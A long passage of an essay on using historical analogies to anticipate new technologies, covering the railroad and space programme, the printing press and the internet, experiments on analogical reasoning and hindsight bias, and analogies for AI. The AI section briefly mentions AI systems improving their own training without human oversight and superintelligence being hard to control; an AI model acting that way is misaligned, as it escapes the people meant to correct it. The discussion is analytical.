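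The evidence for the pattern is thin. Loke looked only at cases where scientists or companies tried to act. He did not collect visible events after which nobody acted, so his cases can't show whether such events make action more likely. Most of his cases come from biology, and he is wary of claiming causes. He also relied partly on AI Impacts' earlier work, so the fact that both treat Szilárd and Asilomar as the leading examples is not independent confirmation.

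We also cannot work out how often early action succeeds. Neither Szilárd nor the Asilomar biologists clearly prevented the harm they feared, but even if half of all such efforts worked, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. These two were not chosen at random, either. Szilárd is famous because the bomb he feared proved possible. If fission had released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, he and his patent would be forgotten, and no survey of early action would include him. Successes might also be missing, because people seldom write histories of accidents that did not happen.

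The cases are better evidence about what can go wrong. They show that a man can correctly predict a weapon eleven years early and have no useful way to tell others, and that one laboratory's refusal can defeat an agreement among all the rest. To learn how common these failures are, a researcher would need a complete list of old warnings, perhaps every danger that scientists raised in one journal in 1950, and would have to follow each to the present. Wise did something similar for ordinary predictions in the 1970s, but neither AI Impacts nor Loke tried it for dangers.

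## Studies that used printing and the railroad to predict later technologies

Szilárd and the biologists at Asilomar started from the science of a particular danger. Historians can help people prepare in another way, by studying what an old technology did and asking whether a new one will do the same. Two such attempts are old enough to check against what happened. In the 1960s, a group of American historians used the railroad to predict the effects of the space programme, and in 1998 Dewar used the printing press to predict the effects of computer networks.

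### Why NASA paid for a book about railroads

The law that created NASA in 1958 required it to study the possible benefits and problems of space activities. James Webb, who took over the agency in 1961, liked this duty. He wanted spending on the Moon landing to also help American education and regional economies, though many of his managers and engineers thought this would distract NASA from spaceflight. In April 1962 NASA gave $181,000 to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in the Boston area, to study the space programme's long-range effects on the country.

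The Academy's committee hoped to build something like an early-warning system that would let NASA anticipate the side effects of its work, detect them as they appeared and adjust. Raymond Bauer, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, did the most to shape the project. The committee included no historians, but it decided the railroad was the most useful precedent. Bauer asked Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to develop the idea.

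Mazlish recruited some of the country's leading economic and business historians, including Robert Fogel and Alfred Chandler. Money was short, so they never met to discuss their chapters. *The Railroad and the Space Program* came out in 1965.

### How Mazlish thought an analogy should work

Mazlish distrusted most historical analogies. He thought people hold on to them partly for comfort, and that a comforting story easily becomes a model for making decisions. His chapter sets out what a better analogy would need.

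A historical analogy should compare whole systems, because a single shared feature is weak evidence. A locomotive and a rocket are both fast and expensive, but "the railroad" also meant land deals, labour, new laws and a great deal of politics (more than 120 members of the British Parliament sat on railway boards in 1872). The analogy should rest on detailed research into what the old technology did, and on as large and fair a sample of its effects as possible. It must also allow for trends, since the society that receives the new technology has already absorbed the old one.

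Mazlish thought this last problem might be insoluble, because some experiences happen only once. The railroad changed how people thought about distance and speed, so no later machine could surprise them in quite the same way.

He ended with five generalisations. A major invention has many effects, which researchers have to study together. Another technology could usually achieve the same economic goal. The invention will help some places and activities and harm others. Its effects change as it develops, and they depend on the country that adopts it. These points are true of the railway, but they are also true of nearly every important technology, so NASA could not use them to predict the particular effects of spaceflight. They are more useful as a list of questions, which would have prompted an official in 1965 to ask who was going to lose from the space programme.

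### What the historians concluded

Fogel had just argued that canals and wagons could have done most of the railroads' work at modest extra cost. He saw that rockets were different because nothing else could reach space, so he expected the space programme's most important result to be knowledge from exploration. He did not expect rockets to transform transport on Earth, since they could save passengers at most five hours compared with the supersonic airliners that would soon be flying.

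Fogel was right about transport, but not for the reason he gave. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde made its last flight in 2003. Most travellers were content with ordinary jets. His emphasis on exploration also looks too narrow, because satellites orbiting the Earth have probably changed daily life more than probes to other planets. Navigation satellites guide ships, lorries and anyone with a phone. But Fogel was writing about NASA, and the American military built the navigation system.

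He also doubted that the programme would produce many important spin-offs, meaning inventions made for space that find uses elsewhere. NASA seems to have ignored him. In its first decade it spent nearly $35 million on studies of its own impact, about half of it on tracking and promoting spin-offs.

Chandler and his co-author Stephen Salsbury, writing about management, noted that railroad companies had often reorganised only after a fatal accident. The parallel held up well at NASA, which changed how it managed its work after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and again after it lost the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. It is less clear that anyone at NASA could have used the parallel, because knowing that organisations learn from disasters would not have helped them predict the next one.

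Other contributors mostly raised questions. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, asked which fields would languish while engineers and money went into space. Robert Brandfon described how the Illinois Central, a powerful railroad with its own goals, had dealt with Mississippi, a poor state. NASA was then setting up a rocket test site there, and he asked whether the agency would train local people or bring in workers from outside, and what it would do about race relations.

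The literary historian Leo Marx wrote about the railroad's effect on the imagination, and Mazlish suggested that spaceflight might similarly change how people saw the Earth. His suggestion was probably the best forecast in the book. Three years later, the crew of Apollo 8 photographed the Earth rising over the Moon, and the environmental movement adopted the picture.

Academic reviewers generally liked the volume, though some found the analogy shaky. Most chapters were about railroads, with a few paragraphs on space at the end, and one did not mention space at all. The economist Kenneth Boulding, writing in *Science*, compared these endings to the "libations to Marxism-Leninism" in otherwise sensible Russian books. MIT Press never issued a paperback, so few students read the book.

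The Academy's project had more influence through *Social Indicators* (1966), which Bauer edited. He and his colleagues wanted the government to collect regular statistics on social conditions, much as it already did on the economy. Unlike analogies, such statistics can reveal an effect that nobody predicted.

### The wrong size of precedent

The historians studied the railroad carefully, but choosing it as the analogy encouraged readers to expect space travel to reach a similar scale. Trains in Britain were carrying hundreds of millions of passengers a year forty years after the Stockton and Darlington opened, while only a few hundred people had been to space forty years after Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight. Dewar, discussing how inventions spread, gives space travel as an example of a technology that remains limited to a small part of the population indefinitely.

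It could have helped if Mazlish had applied his rule about a fair sample to the choice of precedent. If the book had also covered airships or polar exploration, readers would have asked whether enough people would ever pay to go to space. The railroad was less likely to prompt that question because it had succeeded.

### NASA tries again

NASA later paid for another set of historical comparisons, by its former chief historian. *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce* (Launius, 2014) praises the 1965 volume as an overview of early American railroads but says it failed to present a compelling analogy with spaceflight. Launius thinks the railroad could still help with the narrower question of how a government can get private companies to build something the public wants.

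His chapter on the use and abuse of analogies begins with the observation that everybody reasons from past cases every day, usually without noticing and often badly. One of his examples is the habit of treating the 1960s race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a forecast of a race with China. He recommends listing the differences between two cases as well as the similarities before drawing any conclusion.

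Launius then looks at six American cases, including the first transcontinental railroads, the airlines, the telephone and research stations in Antarctica. The government gave the railroad companies land, loans, tax relief and contracts, and he suggests that much of this could be adapted to space. Congress could not grant land on the Moon, however, because a 1967 treaty bars countries from claiming territory there.

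Contracts transferred much better to spaceflight. In April 2011 NASA awarded $269 million to four companies to develop spacecraft for astronauts, and in May 2020 one of them, SpaceX, carried a crew to the International Space Station. But NASA had begun this policy before Launius published his history, so the history did not lead officials to it, though it may have helped them defend it. Launius says that many of the measures he discusses were already under way.

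Launius was less successful when he relied on recent experience. After the satellite telephone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, he warned that some communications networks in space would cost more than they could earn. SpaceX's Starlink network, which depends on cheap launches, now has millions of paying customers. Launius had asked whether cheaper access to space was really the key to everything else. It was for Starlink, but his question came from thinking about rockets, not especially from the railroad.

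### Dewar's parallels

Dewar had only four weeks for his paper, which RAND paid for with an internal award. He started from his contrast between one-to-many printing and many-to-many networks. He then looked for parallels between the two, reasoning that the more he found, the more likely networks were to have effects as broad as those of printing.

He found several in the way people handle knowledge:

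| | Before printing | With printing | Expected from networks | Since 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping knowledge up to date | Manuscripts, with new errors in each copy | Corrected editions, years apart | Books that many people revise constantly | Volunteers have built Wikipedia since 2001 |
| Finding it | Memory | Indexes | Searches of the full text | Search engines became a part of daily life |
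| Owning it | Little ownership | Copyright | The end of copyright, with no clear successor | Copyright survived, with changes |
| Learning it | Listening | Reading | Interactive use, at one's own pace | Common for adults, less so in schools |

His expectation about books came close to describing Wikipedia three years before it opened. He noticed that regular users of online discussion groups wrote and corrected shared lists of questions and answers. He compared this with early printers who asked readers to send in corrections, and concluded that a large group of people would have to write the "Internet book". He did not name the form it would take or predict its social effect.

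He flatly predicted that copyright would not work on networked computers, and he was wrong. He was following the writer John Perry Barlow, who expected ethics and encryption to replace most of copyright law. The prediction looked right for some years, as sales of recorded music fell by about two fifths between 1999 and 2014. Subscription services then brought revenue back to its old level, not adjusted for inflation. These services use encryption, as Barlow expected, but they pay for music under copyright licences.

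The last parallel is unintended consequences. Erasmus wanted a better text of the New Testament so that the Church could reform itself, and Copernicus wanted to repair the old astronomy, partly to help correct the calendar. In Dewar's account, both men used printed texts to pursue a traditional aim and ended up undermining the tradition. He saw the same pattern in networks, for example in the World Wide Web, whose developers were physicists who wanted a convenient way to share their documents.

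### How his predictions fared

Dewar gave a few figures for 2010 that we can check. He expected half of American households to have a computer, up from 28 percent, and 30 percent to be connected to the network, up from 11 percent. By 2010, about 77 percent had a computer and 71 percent had internet access at home. His estimates were deliberately cautious, but they were much too low. They had little to do with printing, because he got them by extending the trends of the time and then lowering the results.

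Dewar's main prediction was that networks would change society as much as printing changed early modern Europe. This is still hard to judge. If we count from the first ARPANET node in 1969, 2026 corresponds to 1507, ten years before Luther's theses. If we count from the Web's opening to the public in 1991, it corresponds to 1485, the year of Berthold's edict. Change may come faster now, as Dewar thought, but nobody knows how much faster. His prediction that the full effects would take decades to see has come true so far, but it also means that the main prediction can't be tested early.

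He expected unintended consequences to matter more than intended ones, and there have been plenty. Facebook began in 2004 as a directory for Harvard students, and in 2018 the company admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar. But many of the largest effects were intended. Amazon, for example, set out to sell things online and succeeded. There is no agreed way to weigh the two kinds of effect, so we don't know enough to say that unintended consequences dominate.

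Dewar also predicted that people who reasoned from the technology itself would usually be wrong, and he named Bill Gates as the leading example. Yet in *The Road Ahead*, twelve years before the iPhone, Gates described a wallet-sized computer that would show messages, maps and photographs and make payments, which is a fair description of a smartphone. Dewar had set mobile phones aside as a separate technology, but most of the world now reaches the internet through them. At least on direct uses, the technologist's predictions were more accurate than the historian's. This fits the record of scored forecasts, in which people predict machines' capabilities more accurately than how societies will use them.

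Some of Dewar's best evidence about social effects came from a colleague's collection of bad behaviour on the network, not from printing or engineering. One man, or his program, answered any message containing the word "Turkey" or "Armenia" with propaganda denying the Armenian genocide. Other people published their enemies' addresses and asked strangers to harass them. Dewar treated these cases as a digression, but they resemble today's troubles more than anything in his parallels does.

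### His advice on regulation

Dewar argued that the countries that regulated printing least had gained the most from it, so governments should regulate the internet as little as possible. The historical claim is weaker than he thought. He himself explains the small effect of printing in China and Korea mainly by their scripts, not by regulation. England required licences for most books, with interruptions, until 1695, and Newton's *Principia* of 1687 carries one on its title page, yet England still took part in the Scientific Revolution. Germany, where no ruler could control the presses, also suffered more than a century of religious conflict, ending in a war that killed perhaps a fifth of its people. Printing was at most one cause of this conflict, but an assessment of printing's effects should include it. Dewar himself says that Eisenstein, his main source, had explored the harm done by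 printing less than any other area.

Events since 1998 do not settle the question. American law mostly protects websites from liability for what their users post, and American companies came to lead the industry, as he would have expected. But China censored its internet heavily from the beginning, and by 2024 its economy was more than ten times as large in dollar terms as in 1998. It might have grown faster with a free internet, but control clearly did less economic harm than he had expected from the example of printing.

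He also advised governments to experiment with policy and watch for unintended results, and this advice has held up better. His model was the group that sets the internet's technical standards. Anyone could join, and proposals went straight into use on the live network, where failures showed up quickly. The two pieces of advice conflict a little, because a government that experiments will sometimes have to try a regulation, as Australia did in December 2025 when it barred children under sixteen from social media.

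### Why the printing press?

People were comparing electronic media with the printing press long before the internet. In *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, Graham (2016) argues that the comparison persists because it is good marketing. A technology company that compares itself to Gutenberg promises investors a revolution with the company in charge. Scholars have a similar incentive to use the comparison. She mentions a history of the media that warns against treating Gutenberg as a clean break with the past, but has Gutenberg and the internet in its title and a printing press on its cover.

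Graham also objects that the metaphor is nearly empty. She builds on a later essay by Leo Marx, who had written about the railroad for Mazlish. Marx argued that people use the word "technology" to cover a huge tangle of machines, companies and laws as if it were one object. Graham thinks people use "the printing press" the same way, to stand for so many effects that they can compare something to it without committing to any of them.

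This objection fits book covers well, but it is only partly fair to Dewar. He says what he thinks the press and the network have in common, and he requires each parallel to involve a change that printing brought about, so we can say he was wrong about copyright. The objection does apply to his largest claim, that the changes will be equally dramatic, because almost any big change could confirm it. He was also less detached than he appears. An engineer at RAND, where Dewar worked, had developed one of the basic ideas behind the internet, which probably made it pleasant for him to see the internet as the successor to Gutenberg's press.

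The more serious fault is one that Mazlish had warned about. Dewar searched hard for similarities with a single precedent, printing, and passed quickly over the telegraph, the telephone and radio because he thought none of them had mattered as much. He would have learned from the telephone that networks tend to end up in a few hands, because people gain more from a network that everyone else already uses. Launius recounts that the American government let one company run the telephone service as a regulated monopoly from 1913. Printing, by contrast, spread across hundreds of independent shops, and a reader of Dewar's paper would have no reason to expect that Google would come to hold an illegal monopoly in search, as an American judge found in 2024.

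### Questions, delays and predictions

In both cases the authors were better at asking questions than at answering them. Hughes and Brandfon asked sensible questions about a space programme that none of them could forecast, and Dewar knew to look at how people would correct and find information. They may not have needed history for this. Brandfon could have asked whether NASA would hire Mississippians without knowing anything about the Illinois Central. But very few other people did ask, so the railroad may at least have drawn his attention to the question.

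Their warnings about delay were also useful. Fogel and another contributor, Paul Cootner, stressed that the railroad's full effect took decades to appear, and Dewar said the same about printing. Someone who remembered this in 2002, when American technology shares had lost more than three quarters of their value, would not have concluded that the internet was finished. But they would also have kept waiting for passenger rockets, because the precedents gave no way to tell which technology would succeed with more time.

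## Experiments on how people reason from past cases

The Academy's committee had already settled on the railroad as a precedent, so NASA's historians did not have to find one. Most people who face something new must think of a past case themselves, decide how far it applies, and judge how much anyone could have known at the time. Psychologists have tested these steps separately, mostly on students.

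### Noticing a useful case

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. The intended solution was to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they add up only at the tumour.

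Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. With a hint that the story might help, 76 percent of 47 students found at least the main idea of the answer, compared with 8 percent of the 50 who read no story.

In a later experiment, the students memorised the general's story and two others, in what they took to be a memory test, and then tried the puzzle. With the hint, 11 out of 12 solved it, compared with only 3 out of 15 without it, and two of those three said they had not thought to use the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well. When students were given only that story, 41 percent solved the puzzle without the hint.

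Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that students without a hint did no better than students who had never read the story. Even the original result may overstate how much the story helps, since students got the puzzle only minutes after reading it. When other psychologists waited six minutes and changed the setting, the benefit disappeared.

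Bearman, Ball and Ormerod point out that experts at work often use analogies without prompting. This can be reconciled with the laboratory results, because experts mostly work on problems in their own field. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people connect two cases much less often when the cases come from different fields and look unlike each other. An engineer investigating a train crash will probably think of other train crashes, but is less likely to think of the printing press. If so, just giving people a list of cases from other fields could help them a good deal.

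But a case that helps people find one answer can also stop them looking for others. In the first of these experiments, students who had read the story about the general proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students who had read no story. Of the students without a story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 percent of those who had read about the general.

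Students also carried over bad ideas about as often as good ones. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress. Of the 22 who thought of using several roads, 9 went on to use several rays. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 then proposed spreading the rays over time, which would not work because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students may not have believed in every idea, since they had to write down even those they rejected. Gick and Holyoak also warn against generalising from a single puzzle.

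### Churchill Hall and Dean Rusk Hall

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether a past case can influence people's decisions through irrelevant details. Students in a course on international conflict read about an invented crisis in which a dictatorship threatens a small democracy, then recommended what the United States should do.

In one version, the officials were briefed in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fled in the boxcars of freight trains. In the other, the officials were briefed in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War, and refugees fled in small boats. Students who read the version that alluded to the Second World War recommended stronger intervention. Yet the two groups did not differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war, so asking them about their analogies would not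 have revealed the influence.

An experiment on one class of students with nothing at stake cannot show how much such details affect a president. But a president has far more associations with past wars than a student does, and has advisers who choose the names and comparisons for him.

### Known, unclear, presumed

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard about the uses of history, designed a procedure to guard against careless analogies. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they tell decision makers to first sort what they believe about the present situation into three lists: known, unclear and presumed. Then, for every past case anyone has in mind, decision makers should list its similarities to the present and its differences. They should discuss what to do only after making these lists.

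One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Officials knew about the death and a cluster of infections at the base, but it was unclear whether the virus would spread. They presumed that if it did, it might kill as it had in 1918, when doctors had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness.

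Neustadt and May also borrow a question from Russell Alexander, a doctor on the government's advisory committee, who had asked what new evidence would make his colleagues change course. This question is the most useful part of the procedure for anyone preparing for a slow change, because the answer gives them something to watch for. The lists require much less than Mazlish's comparison of whole systems, but a busy minister could finish them in an afternoon.

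Neustadt and May's procedure is sensible, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. They rely on case histories, and they already knew how each decision had turned out when they judged how officials had made it.

### Korea, France and Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials used past cases when they decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. He read their papers and interviewed several of them. The officials mentioned many precedents, but he found that the Korean War influenced them most.

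American officials concluded from the Korean War that in Vietnam, too, a communist north was attacking its southern neighbour and American troops could stop it. They also remembered that China had entered that earlier war in late 1950, when American troops advanced towards its border. Khong argues that this explains why President Johnson escalated gradually instead of ordering the heavier bombing some of his generals wanted.

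George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had in effect followed Neustadt and May's advice twenty years early. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum listing differences between the Korean and Vietnam wars. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and a reasonably stable government to support, and the enemy had openly marched across a border. None of this was true in Vietnam, but Ball did not persuade his colleagues.

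Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. Johnson's advisers did compare that situation carefully with their own. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent the president a memorandum that went through the differences and concluded that the United States was not in France's position. So officials could list differences, but they seem to have done it mainly for the analogy they disliked.

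Sceptics suspect that leaders decide first and look for analogies to justify the decision afterwards. Khong replies that these officials used the same analogies in private, and that the Korean analogy explains why they chose the particular option they did, as well as why they fought. The second point is stronger, because officials also have to justify themselves to each other in private. But his evidence covers only one government in one war, which is too little to show how leaders usually behave.

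### Knowing how it turned out

A past case may mislead people who know its outcome. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes giving 100 students in Jerusalem a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group of 20 estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing the result. Each of the other four groups read that a different one of these outcomes had happened, so three groups had false information.

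Students who did not know how a war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent. Students who were correctly told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Students who did not know the result gave a Gurkha victory 21.3 percent, while those falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. In all of them, people who were told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The proportional increase tended to be largest for outcomes that people who did not know the result had considered unlikely.

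Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. A historian who knows that Luther succeeded may likewise pay more attention to Berthold's worries about German Bibles than to the council's worries about the Turks.

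*Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) describes further experiments in which students tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome and largely failed. Others had estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had.

Fischhoff's main worry was that people who find the past unsurprising will learn too little from it. He gives the example of an Oregon prison warden who let a model prisoner out on an overnight pass. The prisoner escaped, and a newspaper said the man's record showed that he could not be trusted. The lesson then seems to be that wardens should refuse passes to prisoners who are clearly going to escape, but such escapes are hard to predict. It would be more useful to admit this and either change the system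 of passes or accept the risk. Similarly, nobody could have prepared for the Reformation by resolving to stop the pamphlet that would divide the Church, because nobody could have identified it in advance.

The replication record is probably better than it looks. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures for this work. The success repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, it found an average bias of 0.60 standard deviations, a moderately large effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no clear difference, and an average bias of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure may be an earlier version of this study, because it also looked at depressive symptoms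 and the database quotes almost the same sentence from both.

In another experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found a gap of about 11 points, close to Fischhoff's. People who first rated the actual outcome in hindsight put it at 58.9 percent on average. When they then tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they lowered this to 49.2 percent. So the bias seems real but variable, and people may be able to correct for some of it when asked.

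People who reason from past cases may also need to correct for what they read, because an account of a precedent may already make the outcome seem too likely. Meuer (2022) studied this hindsight bias in 40 Wikipedia articles and in experiments where 720 people wrote or edited articles.

### Turning analogies into forecasts

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested whether a fixed procedure could make analogies more reliable. Experts received disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, each with a list of possible decisions. In one conflict, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from their government.

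In *Structured analogies in forecasting*, an earlier version of the work, Green asks an expert to list as many similar past cases as she can, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of a list of possible decisions. An administrator, not the expert, then makes the forecast by adopting the outcome of the case she rated most similar. If her closest case was a sit-in that ended with a small concession, the forecast is a small concession.

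Guessing would have been right about 28 percent of the time. Experts who used their own judgement were right 32 percent of the time, and those who followed the procedure were right 46 percent of the time. Among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60 percent. Letting experts work together did not help. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, at least for unaided experts. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that they were right in 28 percent of their high-confidence forecasts and 41 percent of their low-confidence ones.

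This is fairly good evidence for the procedure, though it comes from only eight conflicts. The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret, because experts who can recall several cases and have lived through one probably know more about conflicts anyway. Green also had people role-play the two sides of each conflict, which requires no precedent, and 62 percent of the resulting forecasts were right.

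These conflicts differ greatly from the arrival of printing or the railway. Green and Armstrong could score the forecasts immediately because the conflicts were over and each had ended in a single decision. The effects of a new technology can take a century to appear, and there is no agreed list of outcomes to score forecasts against. Nobody alive has direct experience of the sixteenth century, so the Reformation has no equivalent of the experts who did best in this study. Researchers could also hardly disguise the printing press well enough to test people on it.

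### How long until the first law?

The procedure can still be useful for a narrower question about a technology. Suppose you want to know when the United States will set standards for the safety of paying passengers on spacecraft. The rocket company Blue Origin carried its first paying passenger in July 2021. Here are five earlier cases, with similarity scores that are only illustrative:

| Technology | First commercial use | First national regulation | Years | Similarity, out of 10 |
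|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, United States | 1914 | 1926 | 12 | 8 |
| Steamboats, United States | 1807 | 1838 | 31 | 5 |
| Steam railways, Britain | 1825 | 1840 | 15 | 5 |
| Motor cars, United States | 1896 | 1966 | 70 | 4 |
| Wireless telegraphy, Britain | 1898 | 1904 | 6 | 2 |

Green and Armstrong's rule would take the airlines alone and give 12 years, or 2033. To use all five cases, multiply each delay by its similarity, add the results and divide by the total similarity:

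(12 × 8 + 31 × 5 + 15 × 5 + 70 × 4 + 6 × 2) ÷ 24 = 618 ÷ 24 ≈ 26 years.

This puts the standards in about 2047. But the answer depends heavily on the motor car:

| Change | Estimate | Year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years | 2047 |
| Leave out steamboats | 24 years | 2045 |
| Leave out cars | 17 years | 2038 |
| Score cars 8 instead of 4 | 32 years | 2053 |
| Date car regulation from 1935 | 21 years | 2042 |

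The last row is there because Congress passed the first general federal law on car safety in 1966, but in 1935 it had already regulated buses and lorries that crossed state lines. Someone who counts the 1935 law would get a different answer from the same history.

Neustadt and May's list of differences is useful for deciding how much weight to give the car. American states began registering cars in the early 1900s and licensing drivers soon afterwards, so Congress had less reason to act. No state does the same for spacecraft, which is a good reason to lower the car's score. Another way to limit the car's influence is to use the weighted median of the cases instead of the weighted average. The median is 15 years, and leaving out the car changes it by at most three years.

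Printing is hard to add to the table because the archbishop's edict of 1485 covered only his own province. All five cases were also selected by outcome, since each is a technology that a government eventually regulated. Technologies that don't yet have a first law have no delay to record, and leaving them out makes the estimated delay too short.

The facts about spaceflight may matter more than any of these averages. In 2004 Congress barred the aviation regulator from setting safety standards for spacecraft passengers unless someone is killed or seriously hurt, and in 2024 it extended the ban to 2028. The steamboat law of 1838 came less than three months after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people. A fatal accident on a passenger spacecraft could therefore bring standards years before 2033, the earliest date from these calculations.

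## Which past cases people apply to AI, and how well they fit

In the spacecraft example, dropping the motor car moved the estimate by nine years. With AI, the choice of case can reverse the conclusion. Dynomight's *Historical analogies for large language models* offers thirteen past cases for what such models might do to writing. One is the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that was expected to change how people got about, though twenty years later nearly everybody still walks. Someone who starts from the Segway will prepare for very little, while someone who starts from the atomic bomb will want inspectors in every data centre.

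### AI as electricity

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a "normal technology". They compared it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about great changes and stayed under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Watters (2026) objects to the word as rhetoric in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education.

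Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products from it. Other people then have to change how they work before the products make much difference, and this usually takes longest, as it did when American factories adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and harms of AI come mainly from its use, so they expect gradual effects even if the methods improve very quickly.

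They also have some evidence from AI itself. They looked at about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis-prediction tool sold by the software company Epic helps explain why people are cautious about adopting newer methods. It looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its predictions in testing were partly based on the doctors' own conclusions.

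Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from accidents and attacks. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it has already spread and because a flaw in a model everyone depended on could harm everyone at once. Most of their measures, such as early-warning systems, accident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be, so a reader can accept them without accepting the analogy with electricity. They admit that a few measures might not help in every case. Releasing models openly, for example, makes sense if AI resembles electricity, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

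Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how uneven resilience can be. In *AI #191*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described what was probably the worst day in cybersecurity so far. A leak had revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, a day before the repair was ready, and many small websites had nobody to repair them. It is unclear how much AI had to do with this flaw, and Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right in the long run that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders.

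Other defenders were better prepared. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that later that autumn, American agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to codes that quantum computers cannot break. Cryptographers had worked on such codes for years, and the American standards agency had published the first set in 2024, so nobody had to invent a replacement in a hurry.

### Farming and industry

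Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies work gradually and unevenly, and thinks AI is becoming one. He adds that AI could also be a revolutionary technology if it eventually replaced human labour in most kinds of work. He finds only two close precedents for that: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

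Even farming and industry lack the feature that makes AI revolutionary in his sense, because both needed enormous numbers of workers. So did the economy after the Black Death, which the R Street Institute treats as one of the two clearest cases of deep change within a lifetime. Wages rose after the plague because it made workers scarce. AI that could do most jobs would make labour plentiful, which would push wages down.

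Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests some signs that AI is developing differently from earlier technologies. One would be AI systems materially improving their own training without human oversight. Another would be change overwhelming schools, courts and labour markets within months, when they would normally have years to adapt. These signs are useful to watch for, partly because a government could decide in advance how to respond to them.

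Makrehchi also takes some comfort from the past. He argues that history contains no true singularity, a break so complete that existing institutions stop working, because societies eventually absorbed every shock. One of his examples is the exchange of crops, animals and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. European states absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca empires fell, and epidemics and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas. For those societies, the exchange seems to meet his definition of a singularity.

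### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take the century from 1925 to 2025 as their past case and imagine it happening ten times as fast. In their version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

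If technological change sped up, people would still think at their usual speed and need as much sleep. If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through a century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect something like this because of how fast AI's capacity for research is growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. To see what this could mean, suppose that people do 100 units of research and add 4 percent a year, while AI does one unit and grows 25-fold each year:

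| Year | People | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 |

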